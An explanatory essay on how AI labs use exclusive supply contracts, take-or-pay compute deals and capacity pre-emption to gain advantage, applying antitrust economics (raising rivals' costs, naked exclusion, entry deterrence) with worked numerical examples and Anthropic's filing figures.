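# Exclusive supplier contracts and capacity pre-emption as sources of advantage for AI labs

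## What labs buy ahead, and what kinds of contract they sign

In an exclusive supply contract, a supplier promises not to sell an input to some or all of the buyer's rivals. Capacity pre-emption means building, buying or reserving capacity early enough that a rival's entry or expansion becomes unprofitable or impossible. Economists have long studied both in older industries, and both now matter for AI labs, the companies that train their own advanced general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Labs depend on inputs whose supply grows slowly: leading-edge chips and memory, electricity, data, skilled researchers and, above all, compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs the models. Contracting early can put a lab ahead by giving it more of an input or by leaving its rivals with less, and one contract often does both.

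When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the prospectus for its share sale, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted at least $542 billion of future spending on compute and infrastructure. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion.

### From the foundry to the lab

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, supplies more than 80% of the graphics processors used for AI, according to estimates in the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. It owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. The OECD puts TSMC's share of the most advanced contract chipmaking at 90%, and TSMC's management said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. TSMC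 can buy the lithography machines that print the finest circuits from only one company, the Dutch firm ASML.

After fabrication, a processor still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging before it is a usable AI chip. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK hynix of South Korea makes more than half of the world's supply, and Samsung and Micron are the other big makers. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory dies into one unit; TSMC's main version is called CoWoS. Separate firms used to do most packaging, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel have been bringing it in-house for advanced chips, so one company can control two bottlenecks, fabrication and packaging.

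The chip designer signs the contracts at this end of the chain. Nvidia told investors in its report for the quarter to April 2026 that it had paid premiums, put down deposits and entered long-term supply agreements to secure capacity. It has also announced a multiyear partnership with SK hynix to develop the next generation of memory. The finished chips go to server builders, distributors and cloud providers, which own data centres and rent out compute. The cloud provider signs for land, buildings and power, and the lab signs with the cloud provider.

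A typical lab is three or four contracts away from the factory whose output is scarce. In its accounts, Nvidia separates direct customers from indirect ones, and reports that one unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*, noted that Anthropic relies on a handful of mainly East Asian chip and memory makers for much of its compute, yet the big contracts in the filing are with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

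Some labs buy chips without going through a cloud provider, since Nvidia lists AI model makers among its direct customers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) sorts 25 companies into five layers, from lithography to AI labs, and places Google's parent Alphabet in three of them and Anthropic in one. Anthropic has since begun to lease equipment and data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Outside partners still find the sites and the power for it.

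This affects who is responsible when a lab runs short of computing capacity. A lab with no chip business has no contract with TSMC that would let it block a rival's orders, but it can fill a cloud provider's data centres. A lab can also run short because a chip designer sends scarce chips to other clouds, or because a cloud provider serves its own models first, even if no other lab asked them to.

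### Why supply grows slowly

Advanced chip factories "take years to build", in the OECD's words, and few firms are large enough to earn back the cost. Even existing lines have long queues, and Nvidia reports that it has waited more than 12 months for some supplies. A buyer who needs a new packaging or memory line must also wait for it to be built and tested.

Electricity is no quicker to secure. In its following quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) called expanding land, buildings and energy for data centres a "complex, multi-year process". Nvidia also reported that in August 2026 it agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, with room for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. It expects the first of nine phases in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028, so the wait is roughly one and a half to two and a half years for the first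 phase and longer for the rest.

Researchers take even longer to train. A doctorate, the usual qualification for a research post, takes several years, and few places outside the labs have enough compute to teach people to run very large training jobs.

The OECD cites an estimate that the computing power behind AI has been doubling about every six months. If that pace holds, demand will grow about sixteenfold during the construction of a plant that takes two years to build.

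By contrast, a lab can get existing capacity within months if another company will give it up, though this doesn't increase the total amount of compute. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed for up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX and itself a lab. The compute runs on Nvidia processors that SpaceX owns, and Anthropic expected to have all of it by December.

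### Ordinary reasons for buying ahead

Given these delays, a company would buy early to be sure of supply, even if it had no wish to hold back its rivals. In its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, Nvidia said it had secured inventory and capacity to meet demand "beyond the next several quarters". Labs also have to worry that their suppliers compete with them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", and a contract for a fixed volume gives some protection against that. Aguirre tentatively listed the wish to secure compute for large training runs among the main causes of partnerships between labs and cloud providers. Aguirre also listed strategic competition as a possible cause, and said that these hypotheses still needed testing.

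Early contracts that fix prices also protect buyers from increases. Nvidia says it has raised prices on certain products because its own suppliers raised theirs. Costs agreed in advance also shrink relative to revenue as a business grows. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and 55% of it a year later, which the company attributes to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to. These commitments would hurt just as much in a slump, because Anthropic would still owe for the compute as its revenue fell. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and many of its contracts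 let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

Labs also use contracts to secure finance. A developer can borrow to build a data centre if a credible tenant has promised to pay rent for years. Many labs are not yet credible enough alone, so Nvidia provided guarantees for the Ohio campus. These are capped at $105 billion and can end once OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Suppliers also lend to labs directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a financing line from the chip company Broadcom that pays Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that accumulates instead of falling due in cash. Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each available when Anthropic meets a compute-capacity milestone.

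A lab is harder to accuse of hoarding when its promise to pay is the only reason a plant exists. Its contract then takes nothing from the supply its rivals would otherwise have had, unless the builders would have used the same chips, turbines and workers elsewhere.

### The range of contracts

The table runs from the least exclusionary kind of contract to the most.

| Contract | What the buyer must do | What the supplier must do |
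|---|---|---|
| Spot purchase | Pay the going price for what it takes now | Deliver now, with no duty afterwards |
| Letter of intent | Usually nothing enforceable | Usually nothing enforceable |
| Reservation with prepayment | Pay a deposit or premium in advance | Hold the agreed capacity for the buyer |
| Take-or-pay agreement | Pay for an agreed quantity, used or not | Make that quantity available |
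| Right of first refusal, held by the buyer | Match a rival's offer, or let the capacity go | Show the buyer any rival offer before accepting it |
| Exclusive supply contract | Pay for the input and for the promise | Refuse some or all of the buyer's rivals |
| Naked exclusionary right | Pay for the refusal alone and take none of the input | Refuse the rivals |

In the ranking, contracts down to and including take-or-pay deny rivals only the quantity the buyer has taken, and the supplier may sell them everything else. A right of first refusal is the first contract term in the ranking that restricts whom the supplier may deal with. A supplier can also hold this right over a lab's next order. The ranking is based on the wording of the contracts, and their effects can follow a different order. For example, a take-or-pay agreement for nine-tenths of a factory's output may hurt a rival more than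 an exclusive contract with a minor supplier.

Public announcements often blur these types. Nvidia cautions that declared intentions to buy its products are "often non-binding" and may never become firm orders. Anthropic's agreements with the three big clouds, by contrast, are take-or-pay. Zinner lists minimum spending of $44.9 billion with Microsoft, $110.0 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google, over terms that end between 2033 and 2036. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that an amended filing raised the Google figure to $121.3 billion. Anthropic can end one of these agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, but payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

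The SpaceXAI deals are much looser because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Kahn's figure of $389.9 billion for Anthropic's commitments to its four main compute suppliers includes the full SpaceXAI amount, so nearly a third of it is money that Anthropic may never owe. SpaceXAI can also cancel and use the processors for its own models, so any lead that depends on that capacity could disappear within a few months.

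A long commitment can guarantee a provider a customer without shutting out other buyers. Nvidia has promised to buy $36 billion of cloud services from certain smaller cloud providers, typically over six years, on terms that let the provider stop serving Nvidia and sell to someone else at a better rate. Nvidia's obligation shrinks as other customers take the capacity.

In return for Nvidia's guarantees, the Ohio campus will host only Nvidia's computing equipment, with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases to OpenAI. This exclusive term disadvantages other chip designers. Rival labs also lose the use of the campus, but only because OpenAI has leased it, as would happen under any lease.

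The chip industry's nearest precedent for paying solely to obstruct a rival is Intel's payments to other companies to delay products. The European Commission called these payments "naked restrictions", and the OECD notes that this finding survived the appeals that overturned the Commission's better-known case on Intel's rebates. Intel made the payments as a seller, though, whereas a lab that bought a naked exclusionary right would be a buyer paying a supplier to keep an input from other labs.

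### Three questions to ask of a deal

The type of contract gives only a first indication of its effect on rivals. To judge that effect better, we also need to know whether the buyer uses what it buys, what share of supply is left for others, and how soon supply can grow.

Whether a lab uses the compute it buys is the easiest thing to check, up to a point. Anthropic earned a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that it did not leave large numbers of chips idle. But even full use would not settle whether a lab is overbuying, meaning buying more than it would want if it had no rivals, because a lab with too much compute can always find some experiment to run on it.

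Calculating the share of supply left for other buyers requires a figure for total supply, which rarely accompanies the huge dollar commitments in the news. Half a trillion dollars committed over a decade might be a large or a small part of what the industry will build. The OECD suggests that competition authorities look at shares of forward orders instead of the latest year's sales. That suits this market because some contracts signed in 2026 cover capacity for delivery as late as 2031.

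How long a shortage can last depends on how soon supply can grow, which varies by input and place. A chip designer shut out of the Ohio campus can look for another site. The resulting delay could be a few months or several years, depending on how many other places could offer gigawatts of power by 2028 and whether anyone would have built the Ohio campus without Nvidia's guarantee.

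## How exclusive supply contracts raise a rival's costs

A company can harm its rivals by tying up so much of the supply that the rest is scarce or expensive. Tying up one supplier rarely does much harm, because rivals can go to another. In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) worked out when such deals harm rivals. They use the term "exclusionary right" for a supplier's promise not to serve a company's competitors, or to serve them only on worse terms. Exclusive dealing, organised boycotts and mergers between suppliers and their customers can all create such a right, and Krattenmaker and Salop wanted courts to judge them by the same test.

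The test has two steps. The first is whether the contract unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs. If it does, the second is whether the company that bought the right can now charge more than the competitive price. The second step is needed because a contract can injure a competitor without weakening competition. Krattenmaker and Salop imagine 25 makers of wooden matches, one of which persuades two suppliers of paper clips to stop selling to another match maker. The victim can buy its clips elsewhere or use staples. Even if its costs rose, competition from the other 23 firms and from paper matches would keep the price of wooden matches down.

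An input also has to make up a good part of a rival's costs before its price matters much. If a component goes from $1 to $2 and the other inputs cost $1,000, the rival's total costs rise by only about 0.1%. Compute is one of a lab's largest expenses, as Anthropic's accounts show, so the first step is fairly easy to satisfy in AI. The second is harder because several labs sell advanced models, and a lab that raised one rival's costs would still face the others.

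The excluding company does not need to dominate its own market. Krattenmaker and Salop point out that even in a perfectly competitive taxi market, owners will probably earn more if a city cuts its bus service and no new taxis appear.

### Four routes

*Anticompetitive Exclusion* describes four ways a company can raise its rivals' costs, two of which cut the rivals' supply directly. In one of these, the "bottleneck", the company ties up the cheapest suppliers, so its rivals have to use more expensive ones. For example, a group of railway companies once controlled the only rail bridges over the Mississippi at St. Louis, so other railways had to accept worse terms or build their own bridges or ferries.

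"Real foreclosure" works with ordinary suppliers. The company keeps enough of the total supply from its rivals that they bid up the price of the rest. It can do this with a naked exclusionary right, as the aluminium maker Alcoa did with electricity, or by overbuying. Overbuying raises the company's own price too, so it makes sense only if rivals suffer more. Rivals will suffer more if the company needs less of the input than they do, owns some of the supply, or fixed its price in a long-term contract before the shortage.

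The other two routes work through the suppliers' incentives. In one, the company acts as a "cartel ringmaster" and gets several suppliers to charge its rivals more or refuse to supply them. Suppliers often fail to hold a cartel together because each is tempted to undercut the rest, but the company can watch for cheating and, unless antitrust law forbids it, sue to enforce the contract. Krattenmaker and Salop suggest that courts might skip the second step of the test in such cases, because the suppliers may profit from the higher price whatever happens in the company's own market.

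In the last route, the "Frankenstein monster", the suppliers that raise prices are the ones that haven't signed an exclusive contract. If five equal firms sell an input and a company signs exclusives with three, its rivals must buy from the other two, which will find it much easier to keep prices high. The sum of the squared market shares, which American authorities use to judge mergers, rises from 2,000 to 5,000 for the suppliers still open to those rivals. High-bandwidth memory has only three big makers, so exclusives with two of them would leave everyone else dependent on the third.

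### A worked example

Suppose suppliers can provide 100 units of compute at a price of 1 per unit, and labs A and B each want 50. Any more has to come from less efficient sources at a price of 3 per unit.

If A simply buys 50 units, B buys the other 50 at the same price as before, because A has removed half the demand from the market along with half the supply. Critics of the older antitrust cases used this point to argue that an exclusive contract does not necessarily deprive rivals of supply, and Krattenmaker and Salop agree.

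Now suppose that A signs exclusive contracts for 70 units and still uses only 50. The other 20 sit idle or go to customers that don't compete with A. B gets 30 units at 1 and buys 20 elsewhere at 3, so it pays 90 for what used to cost 50. Its average cost per unit rises from 1 to 1.8. If compute previously made up half of B's total costs, its total costs rise by 40%.

Krattenmaker and Salop measure how much supply a contract closes off with a "net foreclosure rate", which leaves out whatever the company signing the contract was already consuming. B could buy 50 units before the exclusives and can buy 30 after them, so the rate is 40%. A figure of 70% would exaggerate the harm, because A would have used 50 of those units anyway. The rate equals the percentage rise in the input's price only if no new supply can appear and buyers cut their purchases in exact proportion as the price rises. In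 this example, B's average price rises by twice the net foreclosure rate because its fallback is expensive.

B's average cost may be higher than 1.8. That figure assumes that the suppliers of the last 30 units keep charging 1, although they can see that B's alternative costs 3. Unless an existing contract stops them, they will raise their price, and B's total bill could approach 150. Even if the average stays at 1.8, each additional unit costs B 3, and Krattenmaker and Salop treat this incremental cost as decisive for a firm's prices and its decisions to expand.

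### Why would a supplier agree?

A supplier that turns B away loses B's business. Chicago School lawyers and economists therefore objected to the idea that firms use exclusive contracts to shut out rivals. They argued that the supplier would demand full compensation for what it gives up, and that this compensation would exceed the value of exclusion. In their view, firms that sign such contracts anyway must have some other reason, such as lower costs. Aaron Director and Edward Levi made the argument in 1956, and Richard Posner and Robert Bork developed it in the 1970s.

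In the example, B would pay up to 3 for each of the 20 units that A has closed off. If the suppliers can't sell those units to anyone else, A has to match that offer, so it spends 60 on compute it doesn't use and adds 40 to B's costs. A gains only if that increase in B's costs is worth more than 60 to A.

Krattenmaker and Salop accept that this will often rule exclusion out, but give several reasons why exclusion is sometimes profitable. One is that the suppliers may have other customers. If firms outside AI would take the 20 units at 0.9, A needs to top up the suppliers' income by only 2.1 a unit, or 42 in all. If B never makes a counter-offer, perhaps because it learns of the contracts too late, A needs to add only a little over 0.1 a unit.

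The company can also outbid its rivals because consumers bear much of the loss and take no part in the bidding. Krattenmaker and Salop give an example in which exclusion raises the company's profit from 100 to 200, cuts its rivals' profit from 75 to 25 and costs consumers 75. Rivals and consumers together lose 125, which is more than the company's gain of 100. But the rivals will pay at most 50 to prevent the exclusion, while the company will pay up to 100 to secure it.

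A large firm also gains more from excluding a rival, because it collects the higher price on more sales. In another example, a shop spends $650 to keep appliances from a competitor and can then raise its own price by $45. If it sells 90 units, it takes in an extra $4,050, but if it sells only 10, it takes in an extra $450, which is less than it spent.

Suppliers may also hold out. As more of them sign, the remaining ones can charge B more, so each would like to be among the last to sign. Krattenmaker and Salop expect this to make complete exclusion unlikely but still allow partial exclusion. A company can weaken hold-outs by offering to buy a fixed number of exclusives from the lowest bidders, or by promising early signers any better price it gives later.

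The argument is weaker where one supplier already has a monopoly. Such a supplier usually earns most when its customers compete with each other, and it can already restrict its output without an exclusive contract. TSMC is close to a monopoly in the most advanced contract chipmaking, so a company would probably have to pay it a great deal to turn other chip designers away.

### Signers who cannot coordinate

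The best-known reply to Bork is about customers, but it can be adapted to suppliers. In *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) imagine a monopolist who asks 100 customers to promise never to buy from a newcomer. If the newcomer stays out, the monopolist earns 10 from each customer, and each customer loses 14 through the higher price. Customers lose more than the monopolist gains because the high price also prevents some purchases that would have benefited both sides. If the newcomer needed only one customer to survive, any customer could bring it in by refusing to sign, so each would want 14 to sign. The monopolist could not afford to pay 14 for a promise that earns it 10, which is the Chicago argument.

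Rasmusen and colleagues then suppose that the newcomer needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs, so that 90 signatures are enough to keep it out. Paying 14 to each of 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the total profit of 1,000. But suppose the monopolist asks customers one at a time and has already paid 70 of them 14 each. Paying 20 more would cost 280 and secure a profit of 300 from the 30 who remain, so everyone knows it will go ahead. The next ten customers can see that refusing would change nothing, so they sign for free. The monopolist then needs only ten more signatures from the last 20 customers, so none of them can stop it by refusing either. Once the first 70 customers foresee this, they will sign for free too.

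If the monopolist asks all its customers at once, the outcome can depend on what they expect of each other. No customer has a reason to act differently from how it expects the others to act, whether that is signing or refusing.

Segal and Whinston corrected this analysis in 2000 by separating two cases. If the monopolist has to offer every customer the same terms, exclusion depends on customers failing to coordinate. If it can offer different terms, it can pay some customers enough to sign and exclude the newcomer at the expense of the rest, even when customers coordinate well. Rasmusen and colleagues welcomed the correction in *Naked Exclusion: Reply* (1999), drafted before the exchange was published. They also conceded to Bork that exclusion is normally unprofitable and that the exceptions need limited conditions, such as a minimum efficient scale.

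In the laboratory experiment reported in *Naked Exclusion: An Experimental Study of Contracts with Externalities*, Landeo and Spier had volunteers play buyers and a seller. Exclusion was less common when the buyers could talk before deciding, even though nothing they said was binding. It became more common again when the seller could also offer buyers different terms.

For labs, the signers would usually be cloud providers or other suppliers, and the minimum scale would be the amount of compute a rival needs to train a competitive model. If a provider believes that lab A has signed up nearly everyone else, it may conclude that lab B will never reach that scale and that keeping capacity free for it is pointless. The strategy works only if B would give up below that scale. If B can keep operating on 30 units, it will pay a premium for more, and a provider that held out will be better off than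 if it had signed.

Exclusive contracts can also fail to keep out a rival when the customers compete with one another. *Exclusive Dealing and Entry when Buyers Compete* (Fumagalli and Motta) shows that a customer who refuses to sign and buys from a cheaper newcomer can take so many sales from the other customers that its orders alone sustain the newcomer. Among AI firms, this applies best to chips, where a cloud provider that bought cheaper processors from a new designer could undercut its competitors and grow. *Can Naked Exclusion Be Procompetitive* (Gratz and Reisinger, 2011) describes a market in which exclusive contracts even lower the price consumers pay.

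Two other models do not depend on a failure of coordination. *How Does Downstream Firms' Efficiency Affect Exclusive Supply Agreements?* (Kitamura, Matsushima and Sato, 2013) is the closest to a lab's situation. In its model, an established producer can keep out a more efficient one by signing an exclusive contract with a single supplier. An efficient newcomer may need less of the input, so the supplier gains little from its arrival and will agree to exclude it for a small payment. By this reasoning, a young lab that trains good models on little compute is easy to exclude. But if the lab spends its savings on more training, its demand for compute doesn't fall, and the supplier has good reason to want its business.

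The established labs are already in the market, so exclusive contracts threaten to slow their growth. White, in comments on *Naked Exclusion by a Dominant Supplier*, regards this as often the relevant case in practice. In the model White discusses, exclusive contracts limit an existing rival's expansion even though the rival has no entry costs to recover and buyers coordinate perfectly well.

### Penalty clauses

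Aghion and Bolton's *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987) shows that a contract can exclude a newcomer even when the customer may leave its supplier at any time by paying a penalty.

Suppose that a customer values a machine at 100 and the established supplier can make it for 50. A potential newcomer's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without a contract, a newcomer with a cost below 50 enters and sells at just under 50. Otherwise the established supplier charges 100. The customer and the established supplier each gain 25 on average.

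The supplier now offers the machine at 75, with a penalty of 50 for leaving. The customer gains 25 for certain, so it has no reason to object. But a newcomer has to charge 25 or less to win the sale, because the customer must also pay the penalty. The newcomer can do so a quarter of the time, and the supplier then collects 50 without making anything. The rest of the time, the supplier sells the machine and earns 25. Its expected profit rises from 25 to 31.25. The newcomer in effect pays for this increase, and newcomers with costs between 25 and 50 stay away even though they could make the machine for less than the supplier.

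This depends on nobody knowing the newcomer's cost in advance, and on the parties sticking to the penalty. If a newcomer with a cost of 40 appears and the supplier cuts the penalty to 30, the newcomer can sell at 45. The customer still pays 75 in total, the supplier gets 30 instead of 25, and the newcomer makes 5, so the parties have a reason to renegotiate. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that renegotiation on its own eliminates Aghion and Bolton's result. The result returns if the supplier also invests for the sake of the contract, provided that the newcomer has market power and the parties can see the supplier's costs but can't prove them in court. In an experiment, Landeo and Spier (2012), in *It Takes Three to Tango*, confirmed that renegotiation weakens penalty clauses. Having many possible newcomers weakens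 them too. Each has to recover the cost of entering, so a high penalty makes it less likely that any of them will enter and pay it.

In AI, who is harmed depends on which side of the contract owes the penalty. A cloud provider that would owe lab A damages for failing to deliver will want lab B to cover them, so B pays more for compute. Under take-or-pay terms, the lab owes money even for compute it doesn't use. To win work that Anthropic has already promised to Amazon, a new cloud provider has to charge less than the small amount Anthropic would save by leaving Amazon's machines idle. This hurts Amazon's competitors but does not directly affect other labs. SpaceXAI's contracts will hardly deter anyone once either side can cancel them at short notice.

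### What the rival can do

Lab B's simplest response is to look for other suppliers. In the example they charge 3, and the effect of the exclusives depends entirely on that price. If B could buy the missing 20 units at 1.1, its average cost would rise to only 1.04, and A would have gained almost nothing by paying for exclusivity. A lab can find unexpected suppliers, as Anthropic did when it rented processors from SpaceXAI, a competing lab.

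B can also use substitutes, such as older chips or training methods that need less compute. These may cost more per result or lower the model's quality, but they limit what any supplier can charge.

Sponsoring a new supplier takes longer. B promises to buy for several years, and the supplier borrows against that promise to build a plant. Suppose the plant can deliver 20 units at 1.5 after two years. B then pays an average of 1.8 until the plant opens and 1.2 afterwards. A could try to sign the most likely newcomers before B does, a tactic that Krattenmaker and Salop also describe, but it would have to keep paying as long as new ones appeared.

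If B is large enough, it can make the input itself and avoid relying on outside suppliers at that stage. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips. A small lab would struggle to spread the design cost over enough chips, and any lab that designs its own still needs a foundry to make them.

B might also outbid A. Krattenmaker and Salop argue that this doesn't solve B's problem, because paying to avoid exclusion raises its costs just as exclusion would. A may even prefer this outcome, since B's costs rise and B, not A, pays the supplier. If several rivals are in the same position, each may wait for another to act. Some may not want to resist at all, because if A raises its prices, they can raise theirs too.

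### When the prize is a lead

So far, the firm has gained from excluding a rival by charging a higher price. A lab may care more about having the most capable model, which changes the analysis in several ways.

Training compute is mostly a fixed cost, which a lab pays before the model has any customers. Krattenmaker and Salop say that raising a rival's fixed costs usually gives a firm no power over price, unless the rival leaves the market or decides not to expand. They make an exception for quality, because a firm whose fixed costs have risen may choose to make a worse product. For a lab, this would mean training a smaller model or training the same one later, so their exception could be the normal case in AI.

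In a later article, *Exclusion and Antitrust*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1987) observed that exclusion can also hurt consumers without raising prices, by stopping them from falling. Likewise, A could gain a lead while AI gets cheaper every year, and customers could not easily tell what B might have offered them.

The extra cost matters less than how much compute B gets and when. If B's investors will cover a bill of 90, B still gets its 50 units and does not fall behind. If B has only 50 to spend, it can buy 30 units at 1 and fewer than 7 at 3, for a total of about 37. If capability depends on compute and each lab's compute doubles every six months, B will reach A's present level a little under three months late. If no extra compute is for sale at any price, B has only 30 units and the delay is about four and a half months.

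The second step of the test also needs rewording to cover whether any other lab can reach the same capability at the same time. If a third lab is level with A, excluding B gives A no lead. A would have to exclude every close follower and pay for each exclusion.

B also has more reason to fight exclusion when the labs are racing for the lead. When exclusion instead lets A charge a higher price, A can outbid B because weaker competition raises the industry's total profit. A race for the lead is closer to a contest over a fixed prize. Suppose that two labs are level and that first place is worth 100, so each can expect 50. Excluding B would raise A's expected gain to 100 and cut B's to zero, so A would pay up to 50 for exclusion and B would pay up to 50 to prevent it. If both have the cash and know about the contract in time, most of the value of exclusion will go to the suppliers.

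## When it pays to buy capacity before a rival can

A lab may keep more of the gain from exclusion if it moves before its rival is ready to bid. Economists usually study this as a contest between an incumbent already in the market and an entrant deciding whether to join. The incumbent can build so much capacity that the entrant expects to lose money by entering, or buy the capacity the entrant would have needed.

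### Capacity as a threat

Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that established firms deter entry when they have enough capacity to make a newcomer unprofitable, even if some of it stands idle until one appears. This works partly because the firm cannot undo the investment, whereas it could go back on a promise to flood the market.

Holt and Scheffman (1988), in *Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust*, give an example in which the price starts at $10 and falls by $2 for each unit sold by all firms combined. The incumbent has already sunk $1.50 in its plant, and each unit costs it $4 to make. Alone, it sells 1.5 units at $7 and earns $3 after subtracting the sunk cost. An entrant could make one unit, also for $4, after paying a fixed cost of $1. If the incumbent kept selling 1.5 units after entry, the price would fall to $5 and the entrant would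 earn nothing, so the incumbent wants the entrant to expect this. But after entry, the incumbent would make $2 by selling one unit at $6 and only $1.50 by selling 1.5 units at $5, before subtracting the sunk cost. The entrant therefore expects the incumbent to cut back to one unit, so it enters and earns $1.

Now suppose the incumbent first spends $4, which it can't recover, on two units of new capacity that cut its running cost to $2 a unit. If the entrant came in, the incumbent would now do best by selling 1.5 units, so the entrant stays out. The incumbent sells two units at $6 and earns $2.50 after all its fixed costs, compared with $0.50 if it had let the entrant in. Customers pay $6 in both cases, and the economy as a whole gains because the incumbent makes the goods more cheaply. If the new capacity had cost between $5 and $6, the incumbent would still have kept the entrant out, but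 the economy as a whole would have lost.

New capacity deters a rival only if the incumbent would want to use it after the rival enters. Dixit (1979, a working paper published as a journal article the following year) models entry as a game in which the incumbent's earlier decisions shape what the entrant expects to happen next. An entrant that looks ahead will ignore any plant the incumbent would leave idle after entry, so the incumbent in Dixit's model never pays for one, which narrows Spence's argument considerably.

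Holt and Scheffman point out that a take-or-pay contract has the same effect as sunk investment, because it turns a running cost into a fixed one. Suppose a customer's job uses $4 of compute. If a newcomer drives the price down to $3, a lab that pays as it goes will stop taking such jobs, but a lab that owes the $4 anyway will keep taking them, since $3 is better than nothing. The newcomer, which has yet to sign for its own compute, must therefore expect the committed lab to keep competing even when the price falls below $4.

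The contract determines how firm this commitment is. Compute under Anthropic's take-or-pay agreements with the big clouds is close to a sunk cost, whereas its cancellable SpaceXAI deals commit it to much less. A right to sublet also weakens the threat, because a lab that could rent out its spare compute for $3.50 would not use it to serve a customer for $3. However, *Preemptive Investment with Resalable Capacity* (Krishnan and Roller, 1993) found that when capacity is resalable, being unable to commit to a level of output "can help rather than hurt" the incumbent.

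Labs can also move compute from serving customers to training, so a lab is very likely to use whatever it has bought. This seems to satisfy Dixit's condition, but chips used for training don't lower the price a newcomer can charge this year. They deter the newcomer only if it expects to face a better model later.

Holt and Scheffman also warn that when firms set prices for products that differ, an investment that lowers one firm's running costs leads it to charge less, and its rival responds by charging less too. An incumbent that cannot keep the rival out may then do better to commit to less capacity. Labs post prices for access to models that differ, so a big take-or-pay contract could hurt the lab that signs it by starting a price war with rivals it cannot keep out.

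### What each side would bid

The incumbent can try to buy what the entrant needs instead of threatening it. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery worked out in 1982 when the incumbent would outbid the entrant. They studied a patent on a new technology, but their reasoning also applies to a block of capacity that the entrant cannot do without. Chen and Schwartz (2010) set out the steps of that reasoning in *Product Innovation Incentives*.

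Let M be the incumbent's profit if it buys the block of capacity and stays alone in the market. If the entrant gets the block instead, the incumbent earns D and the entrant earns E. The incumbent will bid up to M − D, the amount it would lose through entry. The entrant earns nothing if it stays out, so it will bid up to E. The incumbent wins if M − D > E, or equivalently M > D + E, which means one firm alone would earn more than the two firms would earn between them.

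A monopolist usually earns more than two competing firms combined. If it controlled both firms' capacity, it could match their combined profit by copying their prices and output, and it can normally do better by not competing with itself. If the incumbent earns 100 alone and each firm earns 30 after entry, the incumbent will bid up to 70 for the capacity the entrant needs, and the entrant will bid up to 30. The incumbent wins by paying a little over 30 and keeps nearly 70.

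The result reverses if the two firms' products are different enough. Suppose each would earn 60 after entry, because the entrant would mostly serve customers whom the incumbent's product doesn't suit. The entrant will now bid 60 and the incumbent only 40, so the incumbent has no reason to pre-empt. This only holds if the incumbent can't make the entrant's product itself, even with the extra capacity. That is plausible for labs, since a lab that buys a rival's compute doesn't also get the rival's researchers or methods. In a race for a fixed prize, M equals D + E, so both firms would bid the same amount.

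Chen and Schwartz also split the incumbent's bid into the value of using the block and the value of denying it to a rival. Suppose that, if nobody entered, the incumbent would earn 95 without the block and 100 with it. Of the 70 that it is willing to pay, 5 is for using the block and 65 is for keeping the entrant out. It would buy the block at a price of 4 even with no rival in sight, but at 30 it would be buying mainly to keep the entrant out. In the extreme case, the block has no use value to the incumbent. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) recall that Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist may hold patents that it neither uses nor licenses.

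All this assumes that entry is certain if the incumbent doesn't buy. If the entrant might fail anyway, the incumbent will pay less to keep it out. With a 60% chance of failure and no other use for the block, the incumbent expects 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 72 if it does nothing, so it will bid at most 28. An entrant that shares those doubts would bid 12, but one that is sure it will succeed, as founders of AI labs often are, would bid 30 and win.

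The winner of the block may also resell it. Chen and Schwartz cite an argument by Salant that if exclusive licensing for a lump sum is possible, the market remains a monopoly whoever gets the new technology. In the example with profits of 30 each after entry, an entrant that won the block could sell it to the incumbent at any price between 30 and 70, and both would gain. Antitrust law may forbid such a sale, but where it doesn't, people who don't intend to train a model have a reason to bid for scarce capacity.

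### More capacity keeps coming

A patent on a particular technology comes up only once, but new data centres and chip lines keep becoming available, so an incumbent that has bought one block of capacity may soon have to buy the next. Suppose, as before, that the incumbent earns 100 alone and each firm earns 30 after entry, and that the entrant needs only one block and will bid 30 for any that appears. Buying two blocks costs the incumbent 60 and leaves it with 40, which is more than the 30 it would earn by sharing the market. If it has to buy three, it spends 90 and keeps only 10, so it would do better to share.

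An incumbent that foresees three blocks will therefore let the entrant have the first, because winning it would commit the incumbent to buying two more. If it had already bought two blocks, it would pay 30 for the last, since the money spent on the first two would be gone and 70 would still be at stake.

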